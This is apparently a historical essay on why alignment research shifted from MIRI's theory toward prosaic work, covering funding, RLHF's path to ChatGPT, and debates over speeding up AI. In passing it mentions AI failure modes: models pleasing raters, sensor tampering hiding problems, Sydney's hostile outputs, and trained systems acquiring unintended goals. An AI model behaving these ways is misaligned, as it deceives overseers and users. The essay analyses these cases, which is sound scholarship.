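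After a few months Alice understands why her problem is difficult, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. In other versions she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure how much his work improves humanity's chances of survival.

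This effect could be strong even if nobody decides that the easy problems are more important. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems, and that each year half of those on hard problems give up, as do a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years about 6 people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so the share on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 15%. If the next 100 newcomers divide in the same proportions as the people available to supervise them, and give up at the same rates, about 3% of those who last three years will be working on hard problems.

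Wentworth acknowledges that the model doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones. Its split between easy and hard problems also doesn't match the division between agent foundations and prosaic alignment, since Alice's problem comes from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano co-authored the paper on debate. Under the model, agent foundations would lose newcomers, whatever their views on deep learning, because outsiders find it hard to see progress there. But MIRI's theorists were not in Alice's position in 2016, when Soares scored their progress on theory higher than their progress on machine learning.

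Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that tampering with sensors could hide a problem completely. She wonders whether one could do without reliable sensors, but has no idea where to begin. She turns back to something easier and justifies this afterwards, for example by saying that her work will help align the near-term systems that will then solve the harder problem. According to Wentworth, if someone argues her out of one justification, she will promptly find another. This makes the explanation very hard to test, because nothing Carol could say in her defence would count against it.

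Companies can select ideas as well as people. Wentworth imagines Sam, the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race to AGI. Sam needs a safety strategy, either as political cover or because he is sincerely worried and bad at noticing his own rationalisations. He consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views, if read loosely, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company is even more compatible with racing than what Paul believes.

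The names leave little doubt about whom Wentworth means, though he offers no evidence about how any real company made this decision. If he is right, Christiano's arguments spread because of what they allowed people to do, and an equally good argument with a less convenient conclusion would not have spread. Staff who joined the company later could still sincerely find the arguments convincing, so their testimony would be weak evidence against Wentworth.

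### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's grants are a better test than an imaginary company because Open Philanthropy published its reasons. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI 2016), and MIRI hoped to double its research team again with help from other donors.

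The decision followed an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. One paper impressed its outside reviewer, but Open Philanthropy reported that the work was on the whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the combined results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

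MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their verdict is weak evidence of how much progress it had made. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues more generally that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. A smaller funder with an afternoon to choose between Alice and Bob would have little evidence except what each had produced.

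The advisers also considered whether the theory would be useful if it succeeded, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This is close to Christiano's own argument. The four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, had all co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared the same year and offered an alternative to agent foundations. Yet Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he understood the problem better. Without him, MIRI might well have received less funding.

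Open Philanthropy gave the smaller grant partly because it might be wrong about the research, and partly because it valued having people in the field who thought differently. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. But it warned that renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for the theory that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from the new machine-learning programme, or some other new benefit. Asking for research that is easier to evaluate creates much the same pressure that Wentworth describes, even when the funder has good reasons.

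In 2017, Dewey explained his own doubts about what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled description of how an ideal system should reason and make decisions. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if there was little other alignment research. He knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in an actual AI system, and few AI researchers had come to advocate the approach.

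He lowered the figure to about 10% after taking other research into account. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, a view he based heavily on Christiano's writing. This is the clearest evidence that Christiano's arguments influenced someone who helped decide how the field's money was spent. Soares replied that small early design decisions can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which is still a major source of security flaws.

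Dewey also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from having more people understand both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. He thought highly reliable agent design was less useful for this because few AI researchers liked it. By this reasoning, a subject that attracts few people gets less money, which makes it harder to attract people. Dewey partly offset this by counting the subject's neglect in its favour. He wanted to fund enough of it to find out if he was wrong, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

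The same year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because of a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. This is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. So a funder could be persuaded to support theory too, in this case mostly by one respected expert.

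| Decision | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 (option rejected) | $3 million over two years | $1.5 million |
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 over one year | $500,000 |
| OpenAI, March 2017 | $30 million over three years | $10 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million |

The last of these, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), came from a committee before the previous three-year grant had ended. Open Philanthropy clearly did not deprive agent foundations of money during these years. By late 2017 it was giving MIRI nearly as much per year as it had refused in 2016, and was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. If its money helped turn the field towards machine learning, it was by helping other organisations grow faster.

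The grant to OpenAI was by far the largest. Its $10 million a year was more than the whole field had spent in 2016. But OpenAI then worked mostly on making AI more capable, so only part of the money could have supported alignment research. Open Philanthropy (2017) cared more about the partnership than the funding. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and expected to encourage alignment research there. Open Philanthropy thought leading AI companies and laboratories would be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work and for making their subject respectable. It also thought its work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organisations that only studied risks.

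None of these reasons depends on prosaic alignment being likely to succeed. The emphasis on early AI resembles Christiano's argument that work matters more if AI comes soon. But if Christiano influenced the decision, he could have done so through personal contact rather than an essay. He and Amodei, both at OpenAI by then, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

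OpenAI's early history gives some support to Wentworth's story about Sam. When it launched in 2015, OpenAI emphasised reducing the risks of AI by distributing it broadly. By 2017 it had also published material more consistent with keeping some breakthroughs secure. Both positions allowed it to build advanced AI, and it held the first before Christiano published his main essay. A company that means to build AGI will probably find some theory of safety that permits it, with or without Christiano, but the theory it finds affects whom it hires. Distributing AI widely gives a company little reason to hire alignment researchers, while prosaic alignment gives it a reason to hire people who can experiment on its models.

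### Why mainstream researchers took up alignment

Most AI researchers had no interest in either MIRI's programme or Christiano's, so they never had to choose between them. Funding had already brought some academics into the field. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes how the institute called for proposals in the first half of 2015 and planned to award about $6 million, over three times what the whole field had spent the year before. Individuals and small teams could apply, and academics who already worked on machine learning could most easily propose projects in it.

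The much larger influx after 2020 had a different cause, according to David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who helped write DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modelling. Krueger was surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it raises the kind of fundamental questions scientists usually enjoy. For several years, students wanted to work on it but their professors told them it was a waste of time. Krueger had this conversation about half a dozen times at every conference, and had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

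Language models changed the professors' minds because they made the problem practical. GPT-3 could already do much of what people now expect of a language model, but getting it to do so took specialised skill. Researchers who simply wanted a useful system therefore needed ways to make it do what they asked. Methods such as RLHF were also commercially valuable. Within a few years most of the field accepted alignment as a core technical problem, but still dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

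Krueger remembers a second change that began in 2021 and grew stronger in 2022. Professors who had been in AI at least as long as Krueger began saying they were seriously worried about extinction and asking what they should do. Many were reacting to how well the models worked. This is one person's recollection, and worried colleagues were especially likely to approach Krueger, but it fits the surge in safety papers from people with no known link to the older alignment community.

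Both groups fit the circumstance explanation, because the systems gave them a reason to start. Earlier arguments may still have influenced what they did next. Krueger says the new interest in alignment led people to look at existing research and the concerns behind it, and by then most of that research was about machine learning. If MIRI's theory had still dominated the field in 2020, the newcomers would probably have ignored it and developed their own practical methods, since they needed something that worked on a language model.

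### Whether the easier problems were the right ones

Wentworth's critics mostly accept that researchers prefer problems they can make progress on, but deny that this is a mistake. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. If solving Alice's problem would be worth ten times as much as solving Bob's, but she has a 1% chance of success and he has a 50% chance, then his work is worth five times as much as hers on average, so she is right to stop.

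This works only if Bob's problem is worth something. Wentworth thinks it contributes nothing to aligning a superintelligence, in which case even certain success would be worthless. He says he is assuming this and refers readers to other essays for the argument. His model can explain how a field might come to neglect the most important problems, but it is not independent evidence that alignment has done so. The same reviewer, who was hostile to most of the essay, agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

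The interpretability researcher Leo Gao compared Wentworth's position with earlier criticism of neural networks. Researchers from older traditions in language and vision used to say that the networks learned surface patterns and made no progress towards real understanding, and many still said so well into the GPT era. Gao recalled that GPT-2 was unpopular among academics and that hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on scaling when it came out. At the time, it was unclear whether writing passable stories was a step towards AGI or just an amusement. Experiments on current models might similarly matter for superintelligence even though they do not directly address the hardest problems.

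Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which most work was poor, but that in alignment the poor work also attracted the most followers. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seemed to have. This is a large concession, because interpretability is experimental work on neural networks, and much of the growth in alignment research has been in such work.

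Other critics defended experiments because they correct mistakes. A theorist can spend years on elegant mathematics that has no bearing on any real system, whereas someone who works with a trained model regularly finds out that an idea was wrong. Physicists, whom Wentworth would like to recruit, have experiments and observations to check their theories against. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, argued that even a successful theory of alignment would eventually have to engage with ordinary machine learning. Experimental work was hardly an option before about 2012, but once there were promising systems to study, a sensible researcher with no concern for grants or jobs might have moved to it too. Good judgement and selection would then have pushed the field in the same direction, so it is impossible to tell which had more effect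 just from where the field ended up.

Wentworth also blames recruitment. He thinks that the main route into alignment in recent years has been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science students. He thinks people need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to see any way to approach the hard problems. The hostile reviewer objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of participants in MATS, a leading training programme for alignment researchers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40% of the programme's alumni had a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate.

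So most had more than a first degree, and "typical undergraduates" describes them poorly. But Wentworth was describing the clubs, where people start, and MATS selects people at a later stage. He also denies that a doctorate in machine learning gives the general technical skill of a physicist, so he could accept the figures and keep most of his argument. In any case, recruitment through student clubs came too late to explain why the field began to turn to machine learning in 2016. At most, it helped to sustain that change.

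Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI had supported, pointed to another cause, MIRI's pessimism, which Wentworth leaves out. She argued that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that agent foundations as a whole was hopeless. Even those who took the pessimism seriously were discouraged, because if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so a newcomer might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else.

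## How alignment researchers helped speed up the technology

From 2017 onwards, some of the progress in deep learning came from people who had joined AI companies to work on alignment. They developed the training method behind ChatGPT, and some of them pushed for larger language models. The persuasion and circumstance explanations both leave this out, because they treat the progress as something that happened outside the alignment field and that alignment researchers then reacted to.

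### From backflips to ChatGPT

The method was RLHF, and its first notable success was in training simulated robots and Atari players, not language models. Christiano, Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores determines the prediction. If one clip scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The system trained to earn high scores from the reward model while people went on comparing new clips. They gave feedback on less than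 1% of what it did.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to do nearly as well as one trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. In a driving game, human feedback worked better than the true score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The backflips were closer to the method's real purpose, since it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip.

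The experiments also produced a small alignment failure. In one test, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of people, all at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Other groups had already tried learning from comparisons on simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented it, but they made it cheap enough for deep learning. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage.

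*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how RLHF research moved to language models. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-1, helped Christiano try RLHF on a language model, but the prototype was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, was more convinced that language models were the right systems to study, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on them. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Jan Leike took over from Christiano in 2021.

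| Year | Work | Alignment researchers involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Robots and Atari players learn from comparisons | Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Legg |
| 2019 | OpenAI first uses the method on language models | Irving, Christiano |
| 2020 | A language model learns to write better summaries | Christiano |
| 2021 | WebGPT answers questions by browsing the internet | Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu, William Saunders |
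| Early 2022 | InstructGPT follows written instructions | Leike, Ryan Lowe, Wu, Christiano |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to do what a user asks instead of just continuing a text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had learned by imitation.

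Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3's input included examples of how to follow instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had the examples. The GPT-3 in these comparisons had no extra training. This is easy to miss because the charts show how often each model beat a different one, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had been through only the imitation stage. Ouyang and colleagues used that model as the yardstick because its performance was near the middle of the range.

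ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. According to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of the field, Schulman presented WebGPT as an alignment project because looking things up might make a model more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, though a colleague recalls telling everyone involved that it was obviously a bad reason. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, but dropped the browsing, which had been unreliable. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

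### Larger models

RLHF would have had little commercial use without good language models, which did not come from alignment research. Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment invented the transformer, the network design that GPT models use. Radford's work on GPT-1 had no connection with alignment either.

Safety-minded staff were important in the next stage, the scaling up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei led the push and had GPT-3 trained on 10,000 graphics processors. Around 2018 he had written a long internal document on what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, an early version of the scaling hypothesis. Ngo understands that he wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China as well as to help safety research. Irving supported the strategy. Christiano, the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, so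 he apparently did not think prosaic alignment required building larger models. However, Sebastian Mallaby's history lists him among those who favoured scaling up GPT-2.

Irving had helped persuade a sceptical DeepMind to take language models seriously. After starting work on Gopher, he led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. Demis Hassabis had expected this to fail because it seemed too easy, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main series of models.

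Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that speeding them up would therefore be good. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, because anyone frightened of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to add it to language models. This is not very strong evidence, since a person could reasonably worry about an agent that learns to win by any means in a simulated world and worry much less about a chatbot that learns from people's opinions of its answers.

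### Ngo's charge

Ngo argues that alignment researchers sped up AI's capabilities much more than they advanced alignment. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided. In Ngo's view the later steps mostly never came, and he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research, neither of which got very far. The engineering went ahead anyway, and it closely resembled what a far-sighted person would have done if they wanted only to make AI more capable. The release of ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the industry.

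He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who achieve the opposite of what they set out to do should not have much power, and that other alignment researchers should have criticised them publicly. He originally also faulted Amodei for publishing a paper on how language models improve with scale, but withdrew the accusation after readers supplied evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

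Irving acknowledged part of the problem when he explained why he had joined Britain's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but found them uncomfortable to live with.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano wrote his defence in January 2023, more than three years before Ngo's essay, in response to earlier critics. He had expected RLHF to fail eventually, because people would be unable to judge what very capable systems were doing. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in the problems that would arise if it worked. The methods he hoped would solve those problems, such as iterated amplification and debate, also required systems to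 learn from expensive feedback.

Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced systems, defends working on RLHF before debate on scientific grounds in a comment on Ngo's essay. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to succeed, he argues, they would not have known whether the debate itself had helped or the system had simply benefited from human ratings.

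Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's follow-up work on summaries because the researchers had realised their method would fail if they optimised too hard against the reward model, and had measured when this happened. Ngo found this surprising, and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

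Christiano concedes that he expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Alignment researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on something better suited to small models in the meantime. He considers this the best argument that his work on RLHF had little value.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

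He also denies that RLHF did much to speed up AI. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he argues that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was designed for conversation and easy for anybody to use, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. People would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thinks the effect would have been very similar if ChatGPT had only learned to imitate good conversations.

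Ngo cites InstructGPT against this, but he misdescribes the result. He presents the 175-billion-parameter model that lost to the small InstructGPT as having already learned from good examples, but it was the original GPT-3. The result therefore doesn't show that RLHF is better than imitation. In a more relevant comparison, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT beat the baseline model, which had learned only by imitation, about 73% of the time. That is a substantial advantage, but InstructGPT had also learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 requests, and the baseline model might have done better with as much additional data.

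Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggested that InstructGPT had partly learned to please the particular people who rated it. Ngo accepted that this might make the hundredfold difference in size much less impressive. But contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so learning to please particular raters is unlikely to explain most of its advantage. These contractors came from the same suppliers as the original raters, though, and may have had similar tastes.

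Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a real-world test of how much RLHF mattered. Soon after its release in early 2023, it produced hostile and bizarre messages. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. One plausible suggestion in the discussion was that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent terrible ones. If so, Christiano could be right about the quality of a typical answer, and Habryka about whether a company would dare to release the product.

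Christiano had also seen only modest differences between two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained one by reinforcement learning against a reward model and the other to imitate answers that people had rated highly. If the second method worked nearly as well, reinforcement learning may have mattered little. But both methods rely on human ratings, so research on learning from human feedback could still have mattered a great deal.

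### How much time was at stake

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of this to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting total AI investment as $200–500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. The two then restated their views in terms of time.

| Who made the estimate | What sped up AI | How much sooner AGI arrives |
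|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The 2–5% increase in investment | One to two weeks |
| Christiano | The whole release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| Habryka | The increase in investment due to ChatGPT | Eight to sixteen weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI, and because ChatGPT might have had a very large effect on the race between Google and Microsoft. All of these numbers are guesses, but the two sides differed by only a few months, much less than you would expect from the tone of the dispute.

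### Faster progress later

Christiano also argues that holding back RLHF would have made later progress faster. Researchers call this an *overhang*. While people underestimate language models, they invest little in them, but money and computing power continue to accumulate elsewhere. When people notice what the models can do, progress is much more abrupt.

Suppose, with invented dates, that the cost of the largest training run rises from $10 million in 2020 to $10 billion in 2026. If investors don't notice the technology until 2024, and spending then takes four years to cover the same range, the $10 billion system arrives in 2028. The delay gives researchers two more years before the most dangerous system arrives, but four years instead of six to study the systems in between.

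Christiano prefers the slower climb because he expects most of the useful safety work to happen once people can study systems that are close to dangerous. Someone at MIRI who thought experiments on such systems would teach little and theory needed more time would prefer the later date. So this defence of RLHF depends on the same judgement that led Christiano to prosaic alignment, and should not persuade anyone who rejected that judgement.

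Ngo's more general objection is that progress usually builds on itself, so early work lets people do more later. The overhang argument requires some other limit on progress, but safety researchers used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, which left almost nothing to act as a limit. The best remaining candidate was the supply of computer chips. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power, and Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Ngo adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone.

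Defenders of the argument replied that it concerns how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level of ability, not when it gets there, and that even self-improving software would run more slowly on fewer chips. This answers the point about software but not the one about chips, because ChatGPT helped start the investment boom that is now increasing the supply of chips. Marks, who agreed with much of Christiano's reasoning, thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

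### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF for language models once it became commercially important. His example was Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3's success and liked to build useful things. Habryka did not think Schulman was an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell their models. Christiano doubted this. Habryka wanted an example from a team outside OpenAI that Christiano had not influenced, and he did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

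Ngo notices the same pattern across the industry. People at OpenAI could say that someone else would release a chatbot if they did not, but their main rivals at DeepMind and Anthropic were also alignment researchers who could say the same. If all of them had held back, the delay could have been much longer than any one of them expected. But OpenAI had published the method, which was cheap and built on earlier work by other groups, so other companies had little reason to reinvent it. Once GPT-3 existed, anyone who wanted to sell it had a strong motive to make it follow instructions, and RLHF or something close to it would probably have appeared within a year or two anyway.

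One reader replied to this defence that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. He is right, but this applies to the harms as well as the benefits. If his work brought research on the harder problems forward by a year, it may have brought useful chatbots forward by a year too.

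It is less clear that others would soon have built the large models. Christiano himself thinks the strongest argument that alignment researchers did harm concerns their part in training language models, not RLHF. DeepMind, the company most likely to have built such models otherwise, had shown little interest before Irving arrived. But computing power was getting cheaper every year, which is why Ngo rejects the claim in Karen Hao's book that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. A commenter who disagreed with much of Ngo's essay estimated that the whole safety community could have sped up AI by two to four years at most.

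### Persuasion at one remove

If alignment researchers sped up language models by two to four years, a model like GPT-3 would have appeared between 2022 and 2024 without them, and something like ChatGPT between 2024 and 2026. The professors who took up alignment because language models had made it practical would have done so later, as would many of the students who followed them. Some of the field's later growth that looks like circumstance would then be a delayed effect of persuasion, because arguments about alignment had helped bring people to the companies that built these systems. If the speedup was only a few weeks, this effect is too small to matter, and language models count as circumstance because they were about to appear anyway.

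Neither figure changes the account of how the turn began. It was under way in 2016, before the first paper on human preferences, and the results that MIRI and others were reacting to then owed almost nothing to alignment research. AlphaGo is the closest to an exception, because Legg had given talks about the risks of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind, which built it. But he was responding to the older argument that AGI was possible and dangerous, which MIRI's founders had done much to spread.

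Even in the later years, Christiano's case for prosaic alignment was probably a minor cause of the scaling that mattered most. Amodei was working on deep learning at Google before he joined OpenAI, and Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning, so neither needed Christiano's essay to bring him to machine learning. The decision to build larger models rested on the idea that safety research needed them, which Amodei promoted and Christiano apparently resisted. Alignment researchers as a group may therefore have done a good deal to create the circumstances that later drew others into the field.

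## What MIRI accepted and what it kept rejecting

MIRI's position changed a good deal after 2017, but neither the arguments for prosaic alignment nor the arrival of large language models convinced its leaders that anyone could align a neural network in time. The case for prosaic alignment can be divided into four claims: that AGI may come from machine learning, that alignment research should address such systems, that this research can succeed in time, and that working inside AI companies helps. Christiano acted on all four, but a person can accept one and reject the next. Someone who expects AGI to be a neural network might conclude that nobody should build it, and MIRI ended up close to this view.

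| Claim | Did MIRI accept it? | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AGI may come from machine learning | Increasingly from 2017, and more firmly by 2023 | AlphaGo and growing investment, then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Research should address such systems | In part, through the 2016 programme and some later work by its staff | Current techniques might lead to AGI |
| The research can succeed in time | No | The systems are too opaque and AGI may come too soon |
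| Working inside AI companies helps | Its policy since 2023 implies that it does not help enough | Only a halt looks likely to prevent disaster |

### Private research, 2017 to 2020

By 2018 MIRI had largely accepted that people could build AGI without understanding intelligence. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which Soares wrote with other MIRI staff, pointed out that natural selection had produced human intelligence by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence. This is close to Christiano's premise that AGI might need no fundamentally new idea, but it worried Soares. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet the people it produced want ice cream and video games. Training might likewise produce an AI with goals quite different from those its designers trained it for. He expected AGI built on principles like those of existing systems to be too opaque to align, even if researchers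 made such systems much more robust.

MIRI therefore looked for another way to build AI. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its error. The method works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody knows how the resulting networks work. In 2017 MIRI began work on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares for a method that would apply almost as widely but produce systems people could understand and direct. The new method did not have to be as fast, and Soares warned that its algorithms would not be able to classify images any time soon. MIRI had previously hired an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now wanted software engineers. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

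Soares called the purpose of this work *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of that equation. A modern student can learn to think clearly about this because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares thought people were still similarly confused when they applied words like "optimisation" to AI.

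Outsiders could not judge the new research because MIRI decided to keep most of its results private. One reason was that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks how large a computer's rounding errors could be and does nothing to speed up ordinary calculations, so its inventors could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares also found that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

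Soares expected this policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. It probably also made MIRI less influential. A student who became interested in alignment in 2019 could read OpenAI's and DeepMind's work but not most of MIRI's. So some of the shift away from MIRI's approach in these years may have had little to do with Christiano's arguments or deep learning's results.

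In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed", and Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares did not know whether to blame the theory, the way they had carried it out or the difficulty of the problem, but he thought progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. GPT-3 had appeared seven months earlier, though MIRI did not mention it. Even after this alternative to machine learning had largely failed, MIRI's leaders said they were still quite pessimistic about most other people's proposals and that their next projects would probably not resemble the research popular elsewhere.

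Some of MIRI's work was on prosaic alignment. In 2020 MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger reviewed eleven leading proposals, asking whether each would train a system towards the right goal, whether the system would really adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones. He also devised two variants of debate. MIRI listed this work among its highlights of the year, alongside theoretical work such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents mathematically without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

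### From research to a campaign for a halt

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He would have settled for an AI that almost certainly left some people alive, without proof of safety or perfect values, but he thought that with existing techniques even this was "an overly large ask that we are not on course to get". Soares thought most of the problem was getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the right goal was a much smaller part.

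In 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its main priorities, and it explained the change in early 2024. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to develop the legal and technical means to halt it later. MIRI had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution, while the public had responded better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI still considered the new strategy very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less promising.

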